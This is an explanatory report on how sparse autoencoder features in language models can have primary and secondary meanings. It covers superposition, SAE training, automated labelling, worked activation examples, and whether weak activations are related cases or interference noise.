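# Primary and secondary meanings of sparse autoencoder features in language models

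## What sparse autoencoder features are and how one can have several meanings

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It reconstructs that activity using only a few of its thousands or millions of units at a time. Researchers call each unit a feature and the whole set a dictionary. They hope that each feature will be monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one concept, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge.

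Many features come close to this on the text where they fire most strongly, but are less consistent when they fire weakly. A feature that fires strongly on one famous bridge may fire weakly on other landmarks. Some features also fire strongly on several subjects with no evident connection. Researchers disagree about what these further responses are. They may be related cases of one concept, noise, or separate concepts that training has merged into one unit. They may also be a sign that sparse autoencoder features are the wrong units for describing a model. The answer matters to anyone who relies on a feature's name. For example, an alarm set on a "biological weapons" feature will give false alarms if the feature also fires on ordinary gardening advice.

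### From a token to a vector

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. At this stage the vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Every layer has two parts, as *Curved Inference* (2025) explains: an attention part, which gathers information from other tokens in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as a sum:

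$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. By the middle layers, the vector for "bank" already differs between sentences about rivers and loans, because attention has added information from the surrounding words.

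A neuron is one unit inside an MLP. For each token, it produces a single number, its activation. The simplest way to study a model would be to write down what each neuron responds to.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

That plan soon ran into difficulty because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older image model, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Other neurons are not polysemantic, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that both kinds can occur in the same layer.

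The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis its standard form, which starts from the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activation vectors. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but if the directions may overlap a little, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. When a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, each concept has to spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

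This economy comes at the price of interference. When one concept is active, its vector has a small component along the directions of other concepts, so those concepts look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues studied the trade in very small networks, which they trained to squeeze a list of concept strengths $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then to recover the list. Written out for a single concept $j$, the recovered value is

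$$x'_j = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|W_j\|^2 x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (W_j \cdot W_i)\, x_i + b_j\Big)$$

where $W_j$ is the direction of concept $j$, $b_j$ is a learned constant, and ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The first term is the concept's own signal. The sum is the interference, which always vanishes only if the other directions are at right angles to $W_j$. A negative $b_j$ subtracts a fixed amount, and the ReLU then removes whatever small interference remains.

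In one run the network had 20 concepts and five dimensions. When every concept was present most of the time, it stored the five most important and dropped the others. As the concepts became rarer it stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Rarity helps because two rare concepts seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with each other. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five. The experiment shows that superposition can happen in a network designed to encourage it, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the result carries over to real networks.

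Superposition is one explanation for observed polysemanticity, but polysemanticity can occur without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common concepts, A to D, that never occur together and that each determine a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and guesses among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

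In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that even in Inception v1, the later layers looked incoherent because of flaws in the architecture and weak tools, not because of superposition. Sparse autoencoders were a response to superposition, so a good part of the case for them depends on whether Cammarata is right.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

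If overlapping directions hide a model's concepts, one remedy is to search for the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this approximately. It takes a vector $x$ from one place in the model and passes it through two steps, an encoder and a decoder. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. In slightly simplified notation, their encoder is

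$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The number $f_i(x)$ is the activation strength of feature $i$ on a given token, and it is zero when the feature does not fire. The vector $e_i$ is the encoder direction, and the product $e_i \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ points along it. A negative constant $b_i$ sets a threshold that the product must exceed for the feature to fire.

The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

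$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each feature that fires adds its decoder direction $d_i$, scaled by its activation strength, to a constant vector $b$. The decoder direction can differ from the feature's encoder direction, which determines when the feature fires.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

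The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes most features to zero on most tokens, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because otherwise the network could halve every activation strength and double the length of every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

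A sparse autoencoder's training loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and high total activity, but adds no further penalty when a feature fires on two unrelated subjects. Researchers expect monosemantic features, although the loss does not enforce them, because they believe that the concepts in a model are themselves sparse. If that assumption is right, the reconstruction with the lowest loss should use one feature for each concept.

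Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, the average number of features active on a token, written L0, was below 300, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The later edition of the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), compares 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons and finds the features significantly more interpretable on average.

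Newer dictionaries often replace the plain ReLU. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring features on each token, and the version that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* needs no activity penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and sets any activation below it to zero. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses public dictionaries of both types, in which hundreds of features are active out of tens or hundreds of thousands. The choice of type affects how many weak responses there are to explain. JumpReLU removes the weakest ones, while Top-K keeps a weak response only if it is among the $k$ highest on that token.

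The encoder equation also shows how a single feature can fire strongly on one concept and weakly on another. Suppose a model writes "bridge" and "monument" into its vectors at strength 10, each along its own direction. Suppose also that a feature's encoder direction, of length one, has an overlap (the cosine of the angle) of 0.9 with the first and 0.35 with the second, and that $b_i$ is −2. The feature then fires at 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 7 on bridges and at 10 × 0.35 − 2 = 1.5 on monuments. The arithmetic is the same whether the smaller overlap exists because monuments resemble bridges or because two unrelated directions landed close together, so we can't tell which is true from the activation strength alone.

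### How features get their labels

Training gives each feature two directions and a number in a list, but no name. Naming millions of features by hand is impractical, so researchers use automated interpretation. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this method for neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to write and score a description of every neuron in the older GPT-2. First, a language model reads passages on which the feature fires strongly and writes a label, a short description of what they have in common. Then a language model receives the label and passages that weren't used to write it, and predicts how the feature behaves on them. The label scores higher the closer these predictions are to the real activations. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) lists several versions of this second stage. Some have the model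 estimate the feature's strength on each token, and others ask only whether the feature fires on a passage.

A label can fail because the feature fires when the labelled concept is absent (low specificity) or stays inactive when the concept is present (low sensitivity). Templeton and colleagues measured specificity but reported that sensitivity was harder to measure at scale. Labelling usually starts from the examples that activate the feature most strongly, so a secondary meaning that appears only in weaker examples is unlikely to enter the label, whatever method is used to write it.

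### Primary and secondary meanings

The literature has no agreed term for a feature's further meanings. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, sort a neuron's behaviour into "modes". Cammarata writes of a neuron's "one main job" and its "offshoots". *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* describes multiple concepts, each of which is a cluster of similar inputs. This report therefore uses its own working definitions. A feature's primary meaning is the concept that best explains its strongest activations. A secondary response is any activation, usually a weaker one, on text that the primary meaning does not cover. A secondary meaning is a concept that explains a coherent group of secondary responses. A feature can have many secondary responses but no secondary meaning if the texts that trigger them have nothing in common.

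All three definitions depend on the word "concept", which is hard to define. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples. On that view, the set of inputs that activates a feature is already a concept, whether or not any language has a word for it, and a feature is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. For example, a unit that tracks the entropy of a gas fires both when the gas warms up and when two separate gases mix. An observer who knew no thermodynamics would call the unit polysemantic.

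Four cases look alike in a list of examples but need different descriptions. The clearest is a truly polysemantic feature. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine one that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. A short description of this feature must either join the two topics with "and" or be so broad that it also covers many things the feature doesn't fire on.

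A feature for a broad concept also fires on varied text, but one description covers all of it. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for transit infrastructure that fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. A reader who saw only the ferries and wormholes might suspect two meanings, but the full range of examples makes the shared concept easy to see.

Some concepts come in degrees. A hypothetical "anger" feature might fire at 9 on "furious", at 5 on "cross" and at 2 on "a little put out". The weak examples differ from the strong ones, but all lie on the same scale, and the activation strength indicates where. Templeton and colleagues raise the possibility that strength also tracks the model's confidence that a concept is present.

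In the last situation, a word has two senses, and the feature may or may not share that ambiguity. A feature that fires on "bank" only in financial text is monosemantic. If it fires on every "bank", it has one meaning as a detector of the word but two as a detector of a topic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a similar neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It pushes the model towards the same output, "John", for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

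Whether a feature counts as having several meanings depends partly on the procedure used to test it. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* gathers passages from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorts them into five clusters, has a language model label each cluster, and measures how similar the labels are. Dissimilar labels count as evidence of polysemanticity. With this method, the paper found that a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI's project had labelled "possibly monosemantic" responds to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, among other things. But a test of this type compares descriptions of texts, so it would probably also count the "John" neuron as polysemantic, since passages about password cracking and the Gospels would get dissimilar labels. It can also miss a secondary meaning that appears only at weaker activations, because it uses only the top 1%. Tigges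 and colleagues point out more generally that whether a neuron is judged polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

### A worked example: bridges and monuments

Even when people agree on the concepts, the ranking of a feature's meanings depends on how they count. For example, suppose a hypothetical feature fires on 1,000 tokens in a body of text. Of these, 600 are about bridges, with an average activation strength of 7, and 400 are about monuments, with an average of 1.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each token's activation is close to its group's average.

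| Measure | Bridges | Monuments |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which the feature fires | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) |
| Total activation | 4,200 (87.5%) | 600 (12.5%) |
| Total squared activation | 29,400 (97%) | 900 (3%) |
| Places in the top 20 examples | 20 | 0 |

Monuments account for two-fifths of the feature's firings, so someone who counts firings may well call it a feature with two meanings. They account for an eighth of its total activation and almost none of its total squared activation. The squared total is relevant to reconstruction because the squared length of the vector that a feature adds grows with the square of its activation. A researcher who reads only the top 20 examples will not see any monuments.

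The label "bridges" likewise has a specificity of 60% if every firing counts equally and 87.5% if firings are weighted by strength. Researchers also often sort a feature's non-zero activations by strength and divide them into ten equal groups, called activation deciles. Here each decile holds 100 tokens. The weakest four contain only monuments and the strongest six only bridges, so the label's specificity is 0% or 100% depending on the decile. A JumpReLU threshold of 2 would stop the feature from firing on monuments and make it look monosemantic without changing either of its directions.

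Which meanings count as secondary therefore depends on the measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons that respond to only one thing varies with the cut-off for weak activations and with what one counts as a single thing. Zhang and Wang apply the same distinction to whole features, separating how often a feature fires from its share of the total activation on a token. They argue that evaluations should give more weight to features with larger shares, because mislabeling one of them misrepresents more of the total activation.

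The measures can also give different answers about which meaning comes first. If the same feature fired on 1,400 monument tokens instead of 400, still with an activation of 1.5, monuments would account for 70% of its firings, but bridges would account for two-thirds of the total activation (4,200 out of 6,300) and all of the top 20 firings.

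## The view that weaker responses are related cases of one concept

A feature that fires strongly on one subject and weakly on several others may still have only one meaning. Most concepts have clear and marginal cases, and activation strength may fall as the cases become less clear. If so, the hypothetical "bridges" feature fires weakly on monuments because a monument is a bit like a famous bridge, and the feature doesn't need a second label. The evidence for this view dates mostly from 2023 and 2024, when researchers first looked closely at features' weaker activations, and later work has tested the view.

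### Early evidence from punctuation and scripts

One early example is a feature for apostrophes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries on small models, mainly Pythia-70M, and counted the tokens that activated this feature, number 556, at each strength. Most were apostrophes, especially at the higher strengths. The weaker activations included other punctuation, which they describe as conceptually similar. For comparison, they plotted the dimension of the residual stream that best represents apostrophes. Apostrophes were also common among its highest values but accounted for very little of its middle and lower range.

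This example favors the view, because the method works only for features that fire on a small set of tokens. The same paper also lists GPT-4's labels for the first five features of one dictionary. The features are in arbitrary order, so nobody picked these five for clarity. One label describes a feature for the number 5 that also fires at low to moderate strength on personal names and some nouns. It's hard to see a personal name as a marginal case of the number 5, yet this label scored highest of the five.

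Each script has its own range of character codes, so a program can estimate how much likelier a token is in Arabic script than in text generally, without anyone having to judge what the text is about. Bricken and colleagues used this to measure the specificity of a feature in their one-layer model. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. The share was 98% at activation strengths above 5. Where the feature was barely active, the share was only 25%, which is still about 190 times what chance would predict.

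A Hebrew feature in the same dictionary activates weakly on other languages, especially those with non-Latin scripts. This suggests that the feature may respond to how closely text resembles Hebrew.

Some apparent misfires are faults in the measurement. The program for detecting DNA sequences recognized only unbroken strings of the letters A, C, G and T. Bricken and colleagues looked at random examples where the program and a DNA feature disagreed, and in all but two the feature was right. In one example, the sequence contained a space. In another, the feature fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the sequence. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed.

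The paper's best example for the related-cases view is a feature that fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical writing and more weakly on "special" and "this". All three words come before noun phrases, and the feature makes nouns such as "denominator" more likely to come next. The weaker responses therefore serve the same function as the strongest one, although a reader who looked only at the highlighted words could easily miss the connection because the words themselves have little in common.

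Other results in the paper are less favourable to this view. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random starting point, with a separate dictionary. The closest match to the Arabic feature had a correlation of 0.91 with it but was more specific at the lowest strengths. If the stray activations were marginal cases of Arabic script, we would expect both features to have them to a similar degree. The stray activations must depend partly on the training run, but we can't tell whether the model or the dictionary is responsible because both were new.

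Bricken and colleagues acknowledge choosing these features because they were easy to analyse. For a broader test, one of them scored 412 slices of activation from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. Each slice covered one of 11 equal steps between zero and the unit's maximum activation. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed "quite interpretable". Features' stronger slices fitted the overall interpretation better than their weaker ones. But the steps don't contain equal numbers of tokens. If 90% of a feature's activations lie in the lowest step, that step supplies only one slice in 11, so a good median score is compatible with a label that fails on most of the tokens where the feature fires.

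### The specificity study in *Scaling Monosemanticity*

Because no program can detect a concept like "tourist attraction" from character codes, Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to judge the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller model from the same family. They gave Opus a feature's label and a passage on which the feature fired, with the activating text highlighted, and asked for a score from 0 to 3.

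| Score | How the label relates to the passage |
|---|---|
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text nearby |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to a part of the passage further away |
| 0 | It is irrelevant to the whole passage |

Opus scored about 1,000 activations for each of four features, and the researchers checked some of the scores by hand. The features for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain sciences came from the largest dictionary, and those for popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure came from the smallest. For all four, Opus judged the strongest activations highly consistent with the label and gave lower scores to weaker activations.

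The main evidence for the related-cases view is the weak activations that *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, on similar bridges and on monuments elsewhere. The transit infrastructure feature fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. A through-hole is like a tunnel in that it goes all the way through a piece of material. The paper gives this as an example of a weak response that generalizes the core concept.

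Templeton and colleagues also tested features by holding them at artificially high values. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. With the transit feature at five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. These experiments support the labels for strong activations, but they can't show what a feature does at a tenth of its maximum.

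### Five explanations and their predictions

Templeton and colleagues don't commit to the related-cases view. They list five possible reasons why specificity falls as activation weakens, and these lead to different predictions.

Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. In that case, weak activations should occur where the text is ambiguous. For example, "the bridge" in a story set in California might weakly activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The activation should then jump if the story names the Golden Gate Bridge and drop to zero if it names a different bridge. This explanation doesn't account for weak activations on a passage that is clearly about Alcatraz.

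In its pure form, the related-cases view attributes weaker responses to distance from the central case. A feature may fire most strongly on the best examples of its concept and less on things that merely resemble them, even when the text is clear. If so, activation strength should follow similarity to the best examples. People who know only those examples should be able to predict which other subjects activate the feature, and roughly in what order of strength.

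Both of these explanations treat weak activations as information that the model itself represents, but the activations could also come from errors in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues had already suggested that a learned feature might lie at a slight angle to the direction they wanted to find. An encoder direction that is off by 20 degrees keeps about 94% of its response to the right concept (the cosine of the angle) and picks up as much as 34% of the strength of an unwanted one (the sine). As with bridges and monuments above, the threshold then leaves a strong response to the right concept and a weak response to the unwanted one. A modest error of this type therefore barely affects the strongest examples and shows up among the weak ones. If this is the cause, another dictionary trained on the same model should have different errors.

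Interference between overlapping directions in Claude 3 Sonnet itself would produce the same pattern even if the dictionary had no faults, so retraining the dictionary may not remove such responses. They should be most common where the interfering concept is strongest, and the two concepts need not be similar.

The last possibility is that the label is slightly wrong and the error shows only at lower activation strengths. A better label should then fit both the strong and weak examples and predict new weak examples that weren't used to write it. For Bricken and colleagues' mathematical "the" feature, the label "the word 'the' in mathematics" fits the strongest activations, but a label that mentions the upcoming noun phrase also fits the weaker ones.

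A feature could have one meaning under any of the five explanations, but its weak responses are part of that meaning only under the first two and the last. If the dictionary or interference causes the weak responses, the label may be right even though many of those responses are mistakes. More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a model may store similar concepts along similar directions, so that interference occurs mostly between related subjects.

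### Whether activation strength tracks confidence

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found evidence that bears on the confidence explanation when they studied features that fire together in public dictionaries for two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. For each pair of features, they divided the number of tokens on which both fired by the number on which at least one did. They kept only the pairs with the highest ratios, which left small clusters of features, and then looked at how the activations within a cluster varied from one text to another.

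One cluster in GPT-2 Small has five features that fire mostly on the word "how". Different features respond to its use in questions ("How did you guys meet?"), for degree ("how difficult this issue is") and for manner ("guidelines on how doctors can ethically use"). On clear examples, activation is concentrated in the one or two features for that use. On a phrase such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, activation is split between the features for different uses. Clarke and colleagues tentatively suggest that the split represents the model's uncertainty. They found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-2b for possessives, where features distinguish named people or groups, people in general, and things. Between the clear cases, one feature's activation falls roughly linearly as another's rises.

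If this view is right, many weak activations are related cases of a feature's one concept rather than mistakes or second meanings. For example, a feature for "how" in questions would fire weakly on "how I train you" because the phrase may well be part of a question.

But the evidence for uncertainty depends on a human reader's sense of which phrases are ambiguous. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when these features fire on "how", the model has not yet reached "I train you" or "did you guys meet", which the reader has already seen. A phrase may therefore be ambiguous for the model but not for the reader, or the reverse. A better test would measure the model's own uncertainty, for instance by checking how it divides probability between words that continue a question and words that continue a statement. One could also add an earlier sentence that resolves the ambiguity and see whether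 the activation moves to a single feature.

The distance explanation fits some of these examples equally well. GPT-2 Small has features for each day of the week that fire more strongly on the full name, such as "Friday", than on an abbreviation, such as "Fri". Clarke and colleagues say that strength may correspond to certainty here, but "Fri" in a list of opening hours is hardly ambiguous. It may just be a less typical way of writing the word.

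In other clusters, strength clearly follows something else. One group of features in Gemma-2-2b fires on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. The "some of" feature fires more strongly than the "all of" feature on "many of", but less strongly on "almost all of". In a cluster for number words, two features fire more strongly as the number rises from "two" to "ten". Strength here seems to represent an amount, since a model has no obvious reason to be more confident about "nine" than about "three".

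These results support the idea that differences in activation strength can carry meaning, but give much less support to the idea that this meaning is usually confidence. Clarke and colleagues found their examples in a qualitative search that did not cover every cluster, and for GPT-2 Small they generally ignored activations below 1.5, which may exclude many of the weakest responses. They also found that clusters become smaller and less common in wider dictionaries, so some of the mixing may come from having too few features. However, they suggest that clusters due to ambiguity could persist or even grow as more meanings get their own features.

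Their work also includes an example of a misleading label. One feature in the days-of-the-week cluster looks like a second "Tuesday" feature when examined alone, because Tuesdays activate it most. Comparing its activations with those of the other features shows that it marks a day's name written without a space before it. Someone who labelled it "Tuesday" would count its responses to Mondays and Fridays as related but secondary, when they are ordinary cases of a different concept.

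### Selection, hindsight and what would count as a test

Templeton and colleagues chose their four features because they had straightforward interpretations, which made the automatic scoring more reliable, and they say that the four aren't representative. Features with obvious labels are also more likely to have weak responses that seem related to those labels. The team applied the same scoring to randomly chosen features and found them significantly more specific than neurons from the preceding layer, but this comparison doesn't show that a typical feature's weak responses are related to its label.

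Even the Golden Gate Bridge feature, one of the chosen features, poses a problem for this view. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the feature's median activation falls in the range that Opus scored as irrelevant to the bridge. Judging by eye from the published graph, the post estimates that the label describes fewer than 10% of the feature's activations. A passage about Alcatraz or another suspension bridge should usually score at least a 1, for being vaguely related to the Golden Gate Bridge. A 0 means that Opus rated the whole passage as unrelated. If half or more of the activations score 0, then landmarks and similar bridges are a minority of the weak responses, even if descriptions of the feature emphasize them.

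In reply, one commenter on the post proposed weighting each activation by its strength, because removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. The label would do better by that measure, as "bridges" did in the worked example above. Templeton and colleagues similarly say that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour. This is a good defence of the label, but it doesn't support the related-cases view, because weak responses can have little effect and still be unrelated to the concept.

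A deeper difficulty is that almost any two subjects have something in common, so a link found after the fact is weak evidence that the model represents it. Once we know that a transit feature fires on through-holes, it's easy to say that transit and through-holes both involve a passage through something solid. If the feature had fired on luggage instead, we could have said that both involve travel, and if it had fired on blood vessels, that both carry things.

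A proposed link can be tested by using it to predict new responses. If the transit feature's real concept is "a passage through an obstacle", it should also fire on mountain passes and the eye of a needle, but not on bus timetables or car parks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* tests a different feature this way. That feature fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so the researchers widened the label from typing mistakes to errors in code. Each of these tests could have had the opposite result. Nobody reports a similar series of tests for the through-holes.

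Relatedness also needs a baseline, because a generous judge will find some connection between almost any label and passage. Suppose that Opus gave at least a 1 to 60% of a feature's weak examples when shown the feature's own label, and to 50% of them when shown the label of a randomly chosen feature. Only the 10-point difference would be evidence of a relation. Intruder tests, in which a judge has to pick out the one passage that doesn't belong, include a comparison of this type.

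Similarity between features can also be measured inside the model, without judges, but the measure is partly circular as evidence about weak responses. Anthropic describes a measure of distance between features under which the neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature include features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors basketball team and the 1906 earthquake. People can see how these subjects are related, which suggests that the overlaps between directions are not random. But features with similar directions will tend to fire on each other's subjects whatever the reason for the similarity, so interference would produce the same result. Human ratings of similarity, collected before anyone looks at the weak activations, would be a more independent standard.

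Another way to test for relatedness is to compare a feature's effects. If the feature treats two kinds of text as cases of one concept, it should help the model's predictions in the same way on both. The mathematical "the" feature seems to meet this test, since "special" and "this" also come before the nouns it promotes. The apostrophe feature is more doubtful. When Cunningham and colleagues removed it, the prediction that worsened most was "s", the usual next token in a possessive or in "let's". A lone "s" seldom follows a comma or a full stop, so the feature's main effect would be of little use there, even though all three are punctuation marks.

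## The view that weak responses are noise

On this view, a feature's strong activations show what it means, and its weak ones are by-products of storing many concepts in limited space. There is then no need to explain why a "bridges" feature fires weakly on monuments. People who hold this view usually also believe that ignoring weak activations does little harm. There is more evidence for this second claim, but it doesn't imply that weak activations are meaningless, because they could carry real information that the model hardly uses.

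### How interference produces weak activations

Suppose that a feature's encoder direction points exactly along the direction of concept A, that both have length one, and that the feature's bias (the constant $b_i$ in the encoder equation) is −0.2. Concept B has nothing to do with A, but the model has more concepts than dimensions, and B's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with A's. If only one of the two is present, at strength $s$, the feature's activation is

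$$f_A = \text{ReLU}(s - 0.2) \qquad\qquad f_B = \text{ReLU}(0.3\,s - 0.2)$$

At strength 1, A gives 0.8 and B gives 0.1. The 0.1 reflects only the overlap between the two directions.

Setting any activation below 0.15 to zero removes B at strength 1, but it also removes A whenever A's strength is below 0.35, since 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15. A at strength 0.3 and B at strength 1 both give 0.1, so no threshold on this feature can keep one and remove the other. The threshold also fails to remove stronger cases of B, such as strength 1.5, which gives 0.25.

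Interference from several concepts can also add up. If three concepts like B occurred together at strength 1, the feature would fire at 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, almost as strongly as it does on A. Such combinations should be rare if superposition works as Elhage and colleagues describe, because it favours concepts that seldom occur together. On the noise view, most interference should therefore be weak.

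Weak interference can still account for most of a feature's firings. Suppose A appears on 100 tokens and B on 1,000, always at strength 1. The feature then fires on 1,100 tokens, and 91% of them are about B, even though its encoder direction matches A perfectly. This could explain why Claude 3 Opus rated the Golden Gate Bridge feature's median activation as irrelevant to the bridge, even if the label correctly describes the feature's direction.

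One informal result suggests that many weak activations come from the encoder rather than the model. A researcher replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that picks features for each token one at a time, and reported in a forum comment that the picked features usually had high activations. Ordinary encoders give far more values close to zero. But the algorithm almost always picks a new feature at right angles to those it has already picked, so it may also miss similar concepts that are present together.

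### How autoencoders cut off weak activations

The activity penalty in the standard training loss, which researchers call an L1 penalty, lowers strong activations as well as weak ones. Take a single feature with a decoder direction of length one, on a token where the correct activation is $g$. Training looks for the activation $f$ that minimises

$$(g - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

and the minimum is at $f = g - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a correct activation of 1 becomes 0.9, and one of 0.1 disappears. Researchers call this effect shrinkage. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) credits Wright and Sharkey with the formula and gives it as $g - cd/2$, where $c$ is the weight of the penalty and $d$ the number of dimensions. The $d$ appears when the reconstruction error is an average over dimensions instead of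 a sum.

Despite this pressure, ordinary dictionaries still have many weak activations. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces the problem to the ReLU, which uses a single number both as the cut-off for firing and as the zero point for measuring strength. In the example above, lowering the bias from −0.2 to −0.35 removes the response to B at strength 1 but also reduces the response to A from 0.8 to 0.65. Multiplying every activation by a constant doesn't fix this, because if we scale A back up to 1 at full strength, A at half strength comes out at 0.23 instead of 0.5.

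A Gated autoencoder uses one calculation, the gate, to determine whether a feature fires and another to determine how strongly. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, recommends a version in which the two calculations share an encoder direction for each feature but have separate biases. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pushes down the strength of features that do fire. Because the calculations share a direction, this version is mathematically equivalent to an autoencoder with a JumpReLU activation.

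The table shows each method applied to the example. The Gated feature's gate opens when the input's component along A exceeds 0.35, and the feature has no bias on strength.

| Input | ReLU, bias −0.2 | ReLU, bias −0.35 | JumpReLU, bias −0.2, threshold 0.15 | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 1 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1 |
| A at strength 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A at strength 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
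| B at strength 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B at strength 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The last three methods have the same cut-off, so they all remove the faint A and keep the very strong B. They differ only in how accurately they estimate the strength of what remains.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train JumpReLU dictionaries with a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature, regardless of how strongly it fires. Training raises a feature's threshold as long as the activations right at the threshold improve the reconstruction by less than $\lambda$ on average. If most activations at some strength are false positives, they improve the reconstruction little, and the threshold rises past them. This also removes any real instances of the concept at that strength, as well as any coherent secondary meaning that improves the reconstruction too little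 to offset the penalty.

Top-K autoencoders have no threshold for individual features. If $k$ is 2, B's own feature fires at 0.8, and a third feature fires at 0.4, then the spurious 0.1 from A's feature ranks third and is set to zero. On a token where only one other feature fires, the same 0.1 would be kept. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a JumpReLU dictionary can use more features on some tokens than on others.

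If weak activations are mostly noise, dictionaries that remove them should have features that are easier to interpret. Blind comparisons have found little difference, but they were poorly suited to detecting one. The Gated paper's raters judged 342 features on a scale from 0 to 2 and scored Gated features 0.13 higher than ordinary ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. They mainly looked for explanations of the strongest examples. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed raters examples from the full range of activations, but compared only Gated, Top-K and JumpReLU dictionaries, all of which remove weak activations.

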